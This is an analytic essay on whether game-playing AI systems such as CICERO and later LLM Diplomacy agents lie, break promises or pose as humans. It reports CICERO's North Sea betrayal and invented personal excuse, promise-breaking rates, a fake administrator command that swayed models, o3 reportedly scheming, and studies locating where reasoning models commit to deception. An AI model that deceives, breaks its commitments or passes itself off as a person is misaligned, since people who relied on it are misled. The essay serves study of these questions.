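Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached this level by making CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They say basing its messages on the orders it intended to play maximised its honesty, but concede that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of its designers, made a stronger claim about its honesty, saying it would "never intentionally backstab".

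### The charge that CICERO lied

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject both claims. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so they don't have to settle whether a program has beliefs or goals of its own. In CICERO's games they found what they call premeditated deception, betrayal and bald-faced lies.

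Park and colleagues take their main example from a game in which CICERO played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had arranged the attack before it reassured England.

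From a person, this would be a promise made without meaning to keep it, the worst of the three ways to betray an ally. But CICERO's design allows other explanations. The planner ran again after every message, so it could have switched to defending England and then switched back. More simply, the language model may have written a friendly message that did not fit the plan, and the filter may have missed it. Only a record of the plan behind each message could settle this, and Park and colleagues base their argument on the messages.

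The word "premeditated" is doubtful. Bakhtin and colleagues say that CICERO considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, not its later relationships. It could not have planned to befriend England one year to make an attack easier the next. It could still send England a false assurance within a single turn, which would mislead England just as badly.

The examples of betrayal look more like changes of plan. CICERO, again as France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon after proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, as Austria, it made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and then attacked. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me."

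This answer would be honest if the planner had predicted a Russian attack, though suspicion is a weak excuse for breaking an agreement. But Brown and colleagues report that their language model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves, so the answer may only be what a human player would typically write after an attack like this one.

In the last example, which was unrelated to strategy, CICERO's computers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues knew that the model tended to invent details about a personal life, because people on webDiplomacy often chat about theirs. To reduce this, they blocked about a hundred words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but the block didn't stop this message. CICERO's plans consisted only of orders on the board,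 so no plan could have made the message true. The player was also asking about a real absence, outside the game.

### True when sent, broken by the deadline

Even if every filter had worked perfectly, CICERO could have misled its allies. Suppose it is playing France. With four minutes left in the turn, it plans to keep its Brest fleet out of the Channel and tells England so. With one minute left, Germany offers to help it against England. The planner runs again and finds that entering the Channel now scores higher, so CICERO orders the fleet in. Each message matched the plan at the time, so CICERO was honest in Meta's sense, but England left London open because of a promise CICERO did not keep.

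A single reply could change CICERO's plan. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which CICERO, playing France, has offered England a truce. CICERO withdraws its fleet if England agrees, but if England replies that it can't trust CICERO, CICERO predicts that England will attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. Attacking Edinburgh broke no promise because England had refused the truce, but CICERO could recalculate in the same way after an ally had said yes.

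In a human player this would be a sincere promise followed by a change of mind, not a lie. CICERO's design makes it possible to ask how much a promise counted once it had been made. The final choice of orders maximised

u(a) + λ·log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score from a set of orders and τ(a) is the probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversation. Breaking a promise is usually something a human would be less likely to do, so it carries a penalty. But Bakhtin and colleagues set λ at only 0.003.

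Suppose that after CICERO promises England to stay out of the Channel, the model of human play gives staying out a probability of 90% and entering 1%. The penalty for entering is then 0.003 × log(0.9/0.01), or about 0.0135. If u is on the scale Brown and colleagues use to score messages, where a whole game is worth 1, CICERO would break its promise for any gain in expected score above about 1.4 percentage points. Even if the model gave entering a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be only about 4 points.

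The planner also used a smaller λ for CICERO's own choice than for its predictions of other players. It therefore predicted that others would act more as their conversations suggested than CICERO itself did. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted CICERO to be able to depart from typical human moves when those moves were poor, which is sensible in a game. But it means that CICERO's promises were less reliable than it assumed its partners' promises to be.

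Promises about later turns were even less grounded in a plan, because the planner worked out orders only for the current turn and a model that imitated human players supplied the later ones. In a conversation that Meta presents as a success, Italy says it would need help in 1902, and CICERO, playing Austria, answers, "Of course, happy to do that!" CICERO had no settled plan to help in 1902, only a prediction of what a human in its place might do. In this respect it resembled players who agree to everything and decide later which agreements to keep.

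It is therefore doubtful that CICERO could promise at all. People reconsider their plans too, but a person who has promised something has a reason to do it even when something else would suit her better. A promise affected CICERO's choices only because people who say such things usually do them. If people in the training games had routinely broken a certain kind of promise, the penalty for breaking it would have almost vanished. "I'll stay out of the Channel" was at best a sincere report of CICERO's current plan, with a slight resistance to changing it.

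People in real negotiations are entitled to more than that, though Diplomacy players may not be. Meta hoped that technology like CICERO's would one day negotiate on people's behalf. An agent that did so could keep a list of its commitments and consider only actions that honour them. If circumstances really changed, it could tell the other side before acting.

### What CICERO left unsaid

Meta did not want CICERO to reveal everything. Brown and colleagues compare Diplomacy to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player who honestly announces "rock" will lose. So they added a filter that estimated how each candidate message would change the recipient's moves, and how those moves would affect CICERO's score. When the stakes were high enough, the filter threw out the worst three of eight candidates, and CICERO chose at random from the rest.

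Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of what CICERO could leave out even before this filter. Playing England, CICERO plans to ship an army to Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea, which threatens Russia. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would mind an army in Norway. CICERO sends Russia the same message when the plan does not include the Barents Sea, so Russia cannot tell from the message which plan CICERO is following.

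Nothing in the message to Russia is false, and Aquinas lets commanders keep such plans secret. CICERO's polite question about Norway may well make Russia feel safer than it should, but CICERO has given no assurance about the Barents Sea.

Silence is harder to defend when CICERO has already given an assurance and then changed its plan. In the Channel example, an honest correction would let England defend London, which would lower CICERO's expected score. The filter was not designed to protect broken promises, but it would be more likely to discard this correction than a harmless remark, so an ally would be less likely to get a warning when it most needed one. England would go on believing an assurance that CICERO no longer intended to keep.

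### How often it broke its word

Park and colleagues' examples show that CICERO misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this by running 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO, knowing that some of their opponents were programs. CICERO won 20 of the games.

The researchers trained a program to turn messages into the moves they proposed or promised. They counted a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to a move and then did not make it. They included players who changed their minds without telling anyone, because their allies still acted on a false belief. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and they logged CICERO's plans. They counted a player as persuaded if the player then made a move that another player had suggested and that was not in the persuaded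 player's original plan.

| | CICERO writing to people | People writing to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 6,960 | 2,276 |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people deceive and persuade more than CICERO does. The result for persuasion is fairly solid, since about four in five of the cases their program flagged were correct. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were correct, and it missed vaguer promises, such as an agreement to form an alliance. It might well have missed CICERO's assurance to England about the North Sea.

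CICERO also sent far more messages than people did, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. Across the 24 games, CICERO filled 99 seats and broke 53 commitments to people, while people filled 69 seats and broke 35 commitments to each other. Both broke about one commitment for every two seats, although each copy of CICERO had one more human to deal with than a human player did. CICERO therefore seems to have been somewhat more reliable than its opponents, but by less than the table suggests.

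People suspected CICERO of lying far more often than it broke its word, but they were bad at detecting lies. They correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages they received from other people.

CICERO's victories do not show that honesty wins at Diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which copies of CICERO played each other, some able to send messages and some not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8. If messages mattered as little against people, CICERO could be honest without hurting its chances much, because it was winning by tactics.

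In short, CICERO was not the expert liar that Park and colleagues describe, but it was less trustworthy than Lewis's "never" implies.

### Language models that play Diplomacy now

CICERO is now mainly of historical interest, although some of its parts are still in use. *Should I Trust You?* uses one of its models to flag proposals that would probably benefit the proposer at the expense of anyone who believed them. Newer agents don't need CICERO's elaborate design. *Democratizing Diplomacy* introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. In each agent, one model writes the messages and chooses the orders, and no separate planner links the two.

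To test whether the models kept their promises, the researchers had each of four models play France in eight games against copies of a smaller model. They used GPT-4o to find the promises and to judge whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The rates varied greatly with what the model had promised:

| Model | To stay neutral | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
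|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

These figures are not comparable with CICERO's much lower 0.76%, because they are shares of promises, while CICERO's is a share of all messages, most of which promise nothing. The judge also counted any failure to act as a broken promise, even though the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Orders to support another unit went wrong especially often, and a model that promises support and then writes an impossible order has only made a mistake. The first two columns are better evidence of betrayal, because they cover promises to stay away, which a player can keep by doing nothing.

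*Democratizing Diplomacy* also tested deliberate deception. Researchers told a model playing Turkey, which all the other countries regarded as an enemy, to win them over in a particular way, such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Copies of Mistral Small played all the other countries. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while a fake command to obey, supposedly from an administrator, succeeded 31% of the time. The fake command is much closer to cheating by forging a message from the umpire than to bluffing about a fleet, because it exploits the model's habit of following instructions and has nothing to do with Turkey's position on the board.

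The models also behaved differently from one another. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project by the same lead developer, ran games among 18 models and reported that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated its rivals, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. According to the makers' summary on Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* page, o3 won by lying and backstabbing, and Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These are impressions, given without figures. *Democratizing Diplomacy* offers some support for the one about Claude. It found that models generally came to see other countries as enemies as they gained territory, but that Claude 4 Opus did not.

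Even o3 may have given its agreements some weight. It scored only slightly better than Kimi K2 when the players could negotiate, but clearly better when they could not. The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. If so, its promises restrained it somewhat, although removing messages also changes much else about the game.

Some of these agents also keep private diaries, which may show what a model was planning when it made a promise. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes an entry from the first turn of a game. The entry records an alliance with England against Germany and an agreement with Germany to keep troops out of Burgundy. The two agreements are compatible, unlike CICERO's dealings over the North Sea, because the model could press Germany in the north and still leave Burgundy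 empty. Germany might feel safer than it was, but as far as the entry shows, the model had not promised Germany peace.

Diplomacy leaves room for such ambiguities, so researchers have also tested promises in simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine leading models publicly announced what they would do in a single-round game, then chose their moves. The researchers knew every possible payoff, so they could tell who gained whenever a model broke its word. They found that the models readily did so out of self-interest. Each model knew the payoffs before it spoke, and its position could not change in later rounds, so it had much less excuse than CICERO for changing its plan.

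## AI players who do not say what they are

CICERO's opponents in 2022 had joined a game in which players may lie about their plans, but they had not knowingly agreed to play against a program. Online poker players are in a similar position when someone lets a program play from an ordinary account, and they can also lose money to it. Whether consent to being bluffed covers these cases depends on what the other side is hiding.

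### The cards, the strategy and the kind of player

The rules of poker keep each player's cards hidden, so anyone who plays accepts not knowing what the others hold. The rules neither hide a player's strategy nor require her to explain it, and opponents can learn much of it by watching how often she bets. The rules of traditional games rarely specify whether a player must be a person, because nobody needed such a rule.

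One could argue that the kind of player is just part of the strategy. In the earlier poker example, the caller's odds are the same whether a person or a program decides how often the bettor bluffs. If the bettor may keep her strategy to herself, it seems she may also keep quiet about a program that supplies it.

A card player decides to play before he works out any odds. People choose their opponents and stakes partly by what they think they are facing, and someone who would play a stranger may not want to play software that never gets tired. Hiding the fact that an opponent is a program therefore undermines their consent, just as hiding one's skill before a card game does. Some people also play for the company, which a program may not give them.

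In Diplomacy, whether a player is a human or an AI also matters during the game. Someone playing England may help France in 1902 because he expects a person to be grateful in 1904, or at least to feel awkward about attacking him. CICERO chose its messages for their effect on the current turn, so an ally who tried to build a long friendship with it may have wasted the effort.

Online players often accept not knowing who their opponents are, but this doesn't obviously mean they have agreed to play against a program. Aquinas's rule that sellers must disclose hidden faults suggests, by analogy, that someone who enters a program in a game may keep quiet about it only if its presence doesn't make the game worse for the other players than it appears to be.

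### What Meta told CICERO's opponents

Bakhtin and colleagues write that webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against programs. The researchers did not explicitly tell the people in CICERO's games that one of their opponents was a program. After the experiments, they told all the participants, asked permission to publish their conversations with CICERO, and offered them ways to contact the team.

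CICERO's developers give two reasons for not identifying it to the other players. They wanted to find out whether it could pass as a person, and they expected that identifying it would make it hard to measure its play fairly. In their earlier tests of a program that played Diplomacy without messages, several players said they had tried to find the program to attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was.

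The website's general notice is weak evidence of consent. A user who reads that certain modes include programs could reasonably conclude that the other modes do not. When the results came out, cbrew (2022) commented in *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, praising the work but suggesting that it be repeated with an explicit warning, to see whether good players would find the program's weaknesses or ally against it.

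CICERO also did more than stay silent about being an AI. According to Meta, it sent an average of 130 messages per game, or about 22 to each opponent, in the chatty English of the website's regular players. Only a person could truthfully give its excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend. By Aquinas's distinction, that is pretence rather than concealment, whoever is responsible for it.

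### How people treated a program they knew about

Wongkamjan and colleagues gave the kind of warning that cbrew suggested. They told players before each game that at least one opponent would be a program, paid them at least $70 for about three hours, and asked them to guess which opponents were human. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1, combining the share of the programs a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end.

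Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify CICERO once they know it may be playing. The F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats, so about two in three of the opponents a person faced were programs. A player who called every opponent a program would have had an F1 score of roughly 0.8.

The players also marked which of their own messages were lies:

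| Messages from people | To CICERO | To other people |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Marked by the sender as lies | 273 (5.3%) | 45 (2.0%) |
| Containing a broken commitment | 63 (1.2%) | 35 (1.5%) |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report a wider gap in lying, 3.7% to CICERO and 0.6% to other people, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages that kind of opponent received shows that people lied to CICERO a little under three times as often as they lied to each other. The researchers suggest that people thought CICERO would not hold a grudge.

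That explanation is plausible, but the counts are based on what the recipient was rather than what the sender believed it was, so they don't show that people began lying to an opponent once they recognised it as an AI. CICERO was also winning nearly every game, and people may lie more to whoever is ahead. The figures for broken commitments point slightly the other way, though they are less reliable.

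Even so, the result supports Meta's worry that people play differently against a program. If players who know about a program trust it less and lie to it more, then the concealment denied the people in Meta's games the chance to adjust their play in the same way.

### Programs at poker tables

Poker sites have explicit rules about AI. RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* allows software that collects statistics and records past hands, but bans artificial intelligence that helps players make decisions. The network's security staff monitor the programs running on players' computers during play. The ban concerns who makes the decisions, so a player who types each hand into a solver and follows its advice also breaks it, even if they click the buttons themselves.

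PokerStars, a large poker site, closed Mazur's account in October 2008 and seized the money in it after finding that he was running a bot, a program that plays automatically. The site's email to him, which he published in *Poker Bots*, pointed out that he had accepted its terms, including a clause on automatic players, when he opened the account.

Recent cases are larger. European Business Magazine reports that in January 2026, hours after Martin Zamani exposed a bot farm on social media, one operator banned 98 accounts and divided $156,446, about $1,600 per banned account, among the affected players.

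Running such a program is cheating, however it bluffs, because its owner has broken a promise to the site, and the other players sat down on the understanding that everyone had made the same promise. They accepted uncertainty about their opponents' cards, but the site's rules let them assume that no opponent was a program. The owner wrongs them even if the program plays badly and loses, though in that case he owes them no money.

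The moralists' demand for rough equality between players supports the ban but cannot fully explain it, since poker sites let professionals play beginners. A good program is a greater threat than a good professional mainly because its owner can copy it. One person can run it from dozens of accounts, day and night, and several copies at one table could share information about their cards.

Ballerini defends the stronger player by arguing that a loser who didn't know the difference in skill was rash to play. This defence fails for a hidden program. A beginner who plays strangers for money may be rash to assume that they are no better than he is, but he has reason to assume that they are people when the site has promised to keep programs out.

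Catholic moralists would also want the money to go back to the people who lost it. Operators have sometimes done this. PokerStars paid $80,000 in 2010 to players who had unknowingly faced bots, according to the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling. In *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*, Brzozowski (2025) describes a player who spent four months reporting more than 130 suspected bots to a site. The site banned many of them and confiscated their funds. It gave him a reward of about $3.85 per bot but did not repay what he had lost. Confiscation punishes the cheat but does not compensate his victims if the site keeps the money.

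### The Vatican on AI that poses as a person

Church documents have begun to address this concealment directly. *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, says in paragraph 62 that "misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided". It calls doing so for fraudulent purposes "a grave ethical violation that could erode social trust", and says that using AI to deceive in other contexts, such as education and human relationships, is also immoral. *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, discusses simulated human communication in paragraph 100.

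A hidden poker program that plays for money fits the description of fraud. CICERO does not, since Meta was not trying to take anything from the players, but it still seems to fall under the general warning. It would be hard to accept the defense that Meta only kept quiet and never represented CICERO as a person, because Meta trained it to write like people on the website, gave it a seat that the other players took for a person's, and wanted to see whether it would pass for one.

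The sentence about deceiving in other contexts probably does not condemn every program that bluffs, though it could be read literally that way. A few paragraphs earlier, the Vatican observes that people can no longer assume they will know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and the paragraph just before the sentence concerns simulated empathy. Someone who knows he is playing Libratus and folds to a bluff is mistaken about its cards, but he has not mistaken it for a person or formed a false relationship with it.

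### The duty to disclose under EU law

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that it tells them they are dealing with AI. Providers are the people or organisations that develop an AI system and bring it into use. The current wording of this rule is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It is not required if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, and systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are mostly exempt.

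The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect shortly before then (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. It did not delay the duty to tell people about AI.

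The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it understands the duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Several of its points bear on games:

- AI characters in a single-player video game need no notice if it is clear to all users that nobody else can take part and that the characters are AI.
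- A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement that a website uses AI.
- A system must disclose what it is when someone asks.
- Interaction can consist of actions as well as words, so the duty may reach a poker program that only bets.

The exception for single-player games would not cover an online game of Werewolf that mixes people and language models, because a player has good reason to think that the others are human. In Chambers' legal commentary, *Same NPC, different rules*, a lawyer who advises games companies argues that whether a company must disclose an AI character also depends partly on who actually plays the game. The European Commission expects less of children than of adults when it judges whether it is obvious that a character is an AI.

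CICERO's league took place before these rules applied, and webDiplomacy's general notice would probably fall short of the current standard. A repeat of the experiment might still be lawful without a notice, because the law excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation. Research ethics rules would still apply. A company testing a commercial game-playing agent on unsuspecting players could not use the separate exclusion for testing before release, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

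### Telling players beforehand or afterwards

Meta's two reasons for concealment justify hiding which player was the program, but they do not clearly justify hiding that a program was playing. Researchers can test whether a program passes as a person by telling players that one may be present and asking them to find it. This test is harder for the program, but passing it would be stronger evidence, since people who suspect nothing are easy to convince.

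The worry about fairness is stronger. If six people know which player is the program and attack it from the first turn, the result is a poor measure of how well it plays. But Diplomacy players choose their allies for many reasons, and they often combine against someone they consider dangerous. A program used openly as a negotiator would also have to deal with people's reluctance to trust it. CICERO still won most of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with a warning, but each game included three to five copies of it, so the human players could not easily combine against a single program.

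CICERO's concealment did little harm because no money was at stake, which makes its case much less serious than a poker bot's. But people negotiated for at least 80 minutes in each full game, assuming their opponents were human. CICERO also won a tournament that one of them would otherwise have won.

Telling players afterwards, as Meta did, is better than never telling them, because they could then complain or refuse to let the researchers publish their conversations. But it cannot replace consent, because players have to know what they are agreeing to when they join. If players had lost money to the program, they would also be owed a refund.

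Telling players beforehand that some of them may be programs is much better. Being a program then becomes a hidden role, like being a werewolf, that everyone knows somebody may have. People who don't like the idea can stay away. Others may mistake human players for programs and lie to them more freely, but the human players have accepted that risk by joining.

Researchers could make the notice less disruptive by telling people once, when they sign up for a league, that a program will play in some of the season's games. Players would then have less reason to hunt for the program in any one game. Meta could have done this and still kept CICERO's seat secret.

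A player might ask an opponent directly, "Are you a program?" If everyone has agreed that being a human or a program is a hidden role, a false "no" is much like a werewolf's "I'm a villager". The Vatican would still object to the program posing as a person, and a strict moralist would object to the false statement. The league could avoid the problem by forbidding everyone to answer the question, so that a refusal reveals nothing. A company running such a game commercially in the EU would probably have to identify its programs, even to players who would rather guess.

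## Whether a machine can bluff: intention and responsibility

When a poker program bets a worthless hand and its opponent folds, people say the program bluffed. Aquinas would accept this only as a figure of speech, because he thinks only beings with reason and will can do right or wrong. If he is correct, a moral judgment on a machine's bluff is a judgment on the people who built the machine or entered it in the game. If a machine can intend things, it might share the blame.

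### What makes an act open to judgment

Aquinas sets out his theory of action in the first half of the second part of the *Summa*. He distinguishes what people do deliberately from what they do without thinking, such as absently stroking their beards. Only deliberate acts are open to moral judgment. To act deliberately, a person must know her end as an end, so that she can judge which steps would serve it. She must also want that end and choose a way of reaching it. A player who wants the pot, sees that her cards can't win it, considers checking and then bets has done all of this.

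Aquinas thinks animals don't form intentions. A dog sees meat and goes after it, but does not think of the meat as a goal that it could reach in several ways. He considers an apparent counterexample, in which a hound chasing a stag reaches a three-way fork. The hound sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that orderly movement is evidence of reason, but the reason need not be in the thing that moves. An arrow flies at the target because an archer aimed it, and clocks keep time because someone made them to. He credits the hound's cleverness to God, who made the hound.

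A poker program fits the comparison with the clock fairly well. It fits less well with Aquinas's other argument, that animals of one kind all act alike, which he takes as a sign that they don't choose. Libratus might bet a weak hand once and check the same hand the next time, but it does so by drawing a random number against odds fixed by its strategy. A person who rolled dice to decide whether to bluff would have chosen when she decided to roll them.

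Under Aquinas's definition, a lie goes *contra mentem*, against the speaker's own mind, so a speaker can lie only if she thinks one thing while saying another. A parrot that squawks "This is a frog" over a cockroach card says something materially false, but it can't commit the formal falsehood that makes a lie, because it has no belief about the card. Whether a language model could lie by writing "I'm a villager" therefore depends on whether anything in it amounts to thinking that it is a werewolf. That question comes before any question about what the model is trying to achieve.

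### Recent Catholic teaching

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* largely agrees with Aquinas. Paragraph 39 states that between a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", meaning someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. *Magnifica Humanitas*, in paragraphs 98 and 99, likewise denies that AI systems have a moral conscience. It also describes them as "cultivated" more than built, which makes them somewhat unlike clocks. A clockmaker understands every part of a clock, but AI developers set the conditions in which a system develops without deciding every detail of the result.

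In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk (2026) argues that an AI can never be a "witness". He takes the word from Plato, whose Socrates tells Polus that he will have achieved nothing unless he makes Polus himself his one witness. A witness in this sense sees the truth for himself and stands by it. People who discover that they have contradicted themselves on something important feel ashamed, and some change their lives. Pakaluk thinks an AI cannot do this because it belongs to no community before which it could feel shame, exists only in separate sessions, and will affirm a contradiction if a user's prompt calls for one. He adds that in an AI there is no difference between what it senses about itself and how it represents itself.

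Pakaluk's argument extends to lies, though they are not his subject. A liar offers himself as a witness and then testifies falsely. If a model cannot vouch for anything, it cannot vouch falsely, so its "I'm a villager", like the parrot's frog, is not a lie.

The argument is more convincing about shame and commitment than about the lack of any inner state. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, mentions research by Burns and colleagues, who recovered knowledge from a model's internal activity rather than from its answers. So a model may have an inner state that its words can contradict, even if it can't be ashamed of the contradiction.

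Catholic scholars also debated in 2026 whether an AI can be virtuous. Mares reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* on a March conference at the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome. Father Jean Gové, who coordinates an AI research group within a Vatican department, read aloud passages from the constitution in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", and the audience of Thomists laughed. Gové objected that the document neither defines the good nor ranks goods, but he hoped it would make Claude "a safer tool".

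Father Alejandro Crosthwaite, a Dominican, argued that virtue is right reason in an agent that determines itself and "is not correct output." On this view, a language model can have neither the virtue of truthfulness, even if it never states a falsehood, nor the vice of lying, however often it bluffs. He reasons that a model predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns and does not deliberate. This is the weakest step in his argument, because prediction describes how a model produces text, and some models now write out long comparisons of their options before they act. Crosthwaite would call that an imitation of deliberation. He may be right, but the fact that models predict text is not enough to show it.

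### Deception without a mind

Many researchers who want to detect deception define belief and intention by behaviour, so that they can proceed before this dispute is settled. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has one.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt a definition in this spirit that Ward and three colleagues proposed in 2023. A system S deceives T about some proposition if:

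- S intentionally causes T's decision or action
- T accepts the proposition, which is false
- S does not itself operate as though the proposition were true.

Believing or accepting something, in this sense, means acting differently depending on whether it is true. S does not have to say anything false, so the definition covers silent bluffs as well as spoken ones.

The definition still needs an account of intention that can apply to a program, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He would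 still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

The test works well on a poker program that exploits a timid opponent. Suppose the pot is 100, the bet is 100, and the opponent folds to three bets in four. A bluff with a worthless hand then earns 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100, or 50 on average, while a check earns nothing. If checking won the pot just as often as bluffing does, it would earn 75 on average and the program would have no reason to bluff, so the program intends the fold.

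The program also meets the rest of the definition if it bets all its strong hands but only some of its weak ones, since it does not treat a weak hand as if it were strong. An opponent who folds to a bet on a weak hand acts as he would if he knew the program was strong. He therefore accepts something false in the behavioural sense, and by this definition the program has deceived him.

The result changes at equilibrium, where the opponent calls half the time and a bluff earns nothing, the same as a check. Ward and colleagues' full definition counts an outcome as intended only if the alternative would be worse without the guarantee. Here checking is already as good as bluffing, so the program does not count as intending the fold. It would be odd if a program stopped intending to deceive once it bluffed perfectly. The test probably goes wrong because it holds the opponent's strategy fixed, whereas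 an equilibrium bluff is meant to stop him from always folding to strong hands.

Even when the test finds an intention, that intention is not quite the one the Catechism describes. The 2023 definition requires the deceiver to intend the other agent's decision, while the Catechism's liar intends to lead someone into error. For example, a poker program that learns from its winnings gains when opponents fold, regardless of what they believe.

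Starace and colleagues conclude that CICERO deceived players both about its plans and about being human. The first conclusion is reasonable for messages that hid an attack, but the second is doubtful if deceiving someone about something means intending them to be mistaken about it. Meta decided to conceal that CICERO was an AI, and the planner's scores for orders on the board did not depend on whether the other players took it for a person.

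Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, GPT-4 stopped hinting, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", not "apple". Researchers could run a similar test in Werewolf by telling a model that the village has already decided to spare it, then seeing whether it still claims to be a villager.

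The results would be hard to interpret. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. More likely, the added sentence revealed what the instructions were for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes the general problem that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that is told it is safe may therefore behave differently only because it has started playing a different role.

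### The point where a model commits to a bluff

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the moment when a model settles on deceiving. They tested four open models that write out their reasoning before acting, in five settings: a bluffing card game, guidance through a maze, investment advice, used-car sales and job offers. They did not tell the models to deceive, but in every setting a model could gain by doing so.

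The card game is a two-player version of Bluff, or Cheat, in which putting cards face down counts as claiming that they are all of a certain rank. A player may also put down no cards, which counts as honest, so nobody has to make a false claim.

Merrill and Srivastava cut off a finished piece of reasoning after a given sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. They call a jump of more than 30 percentage points in that rate from one sentence to the next a commitment juncture, and a fall of the same size a commitment to honesty. For example, a rise from 12 of 50 continuations (24%) to 35 of 50 (70%) would be a commitment juncture. They analysed 100,000 pieces of reasoning, half of which ended in deception. The table gives the results for Bluff.

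| Model | Deceptive plays with a commitment to deceive | Average position of that point in the reasoning | Honest plays with a commitment to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 38.6% | 73% of the way through | 12.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44.4% | 67% | 18.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 63% | 10.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1% | 55% | 49.0% |

Most of the deceptive plays had no such point. In those cases the model was presumably either likely to deceive from the start or moved gradually towards deception.

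Where there was a sharp change, people could usually see it too. Merrill and Srivastava showed workers extracts from reasoning that would end in deception. A majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when the extract stopped just before the key sentence, and in 79% when it included that sentence. Other workers had to find the sentence themselves. About a third of the time they answered that no decision was clear, but when a majority picked a sentence, their choice matched the method's in 97% of cases.

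The change also showed in the models' internal activity. Merrill and Srivastava identified small groups of attention heads, components that control which earlier words a model draws on. Replacing the activity of those heads with activity from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 46% to 75% less likely in Bluff, depending on the model. They chose the heads using Bluff alone, but the same replacement also produced reductions of 31% to 77% in the other four settings.

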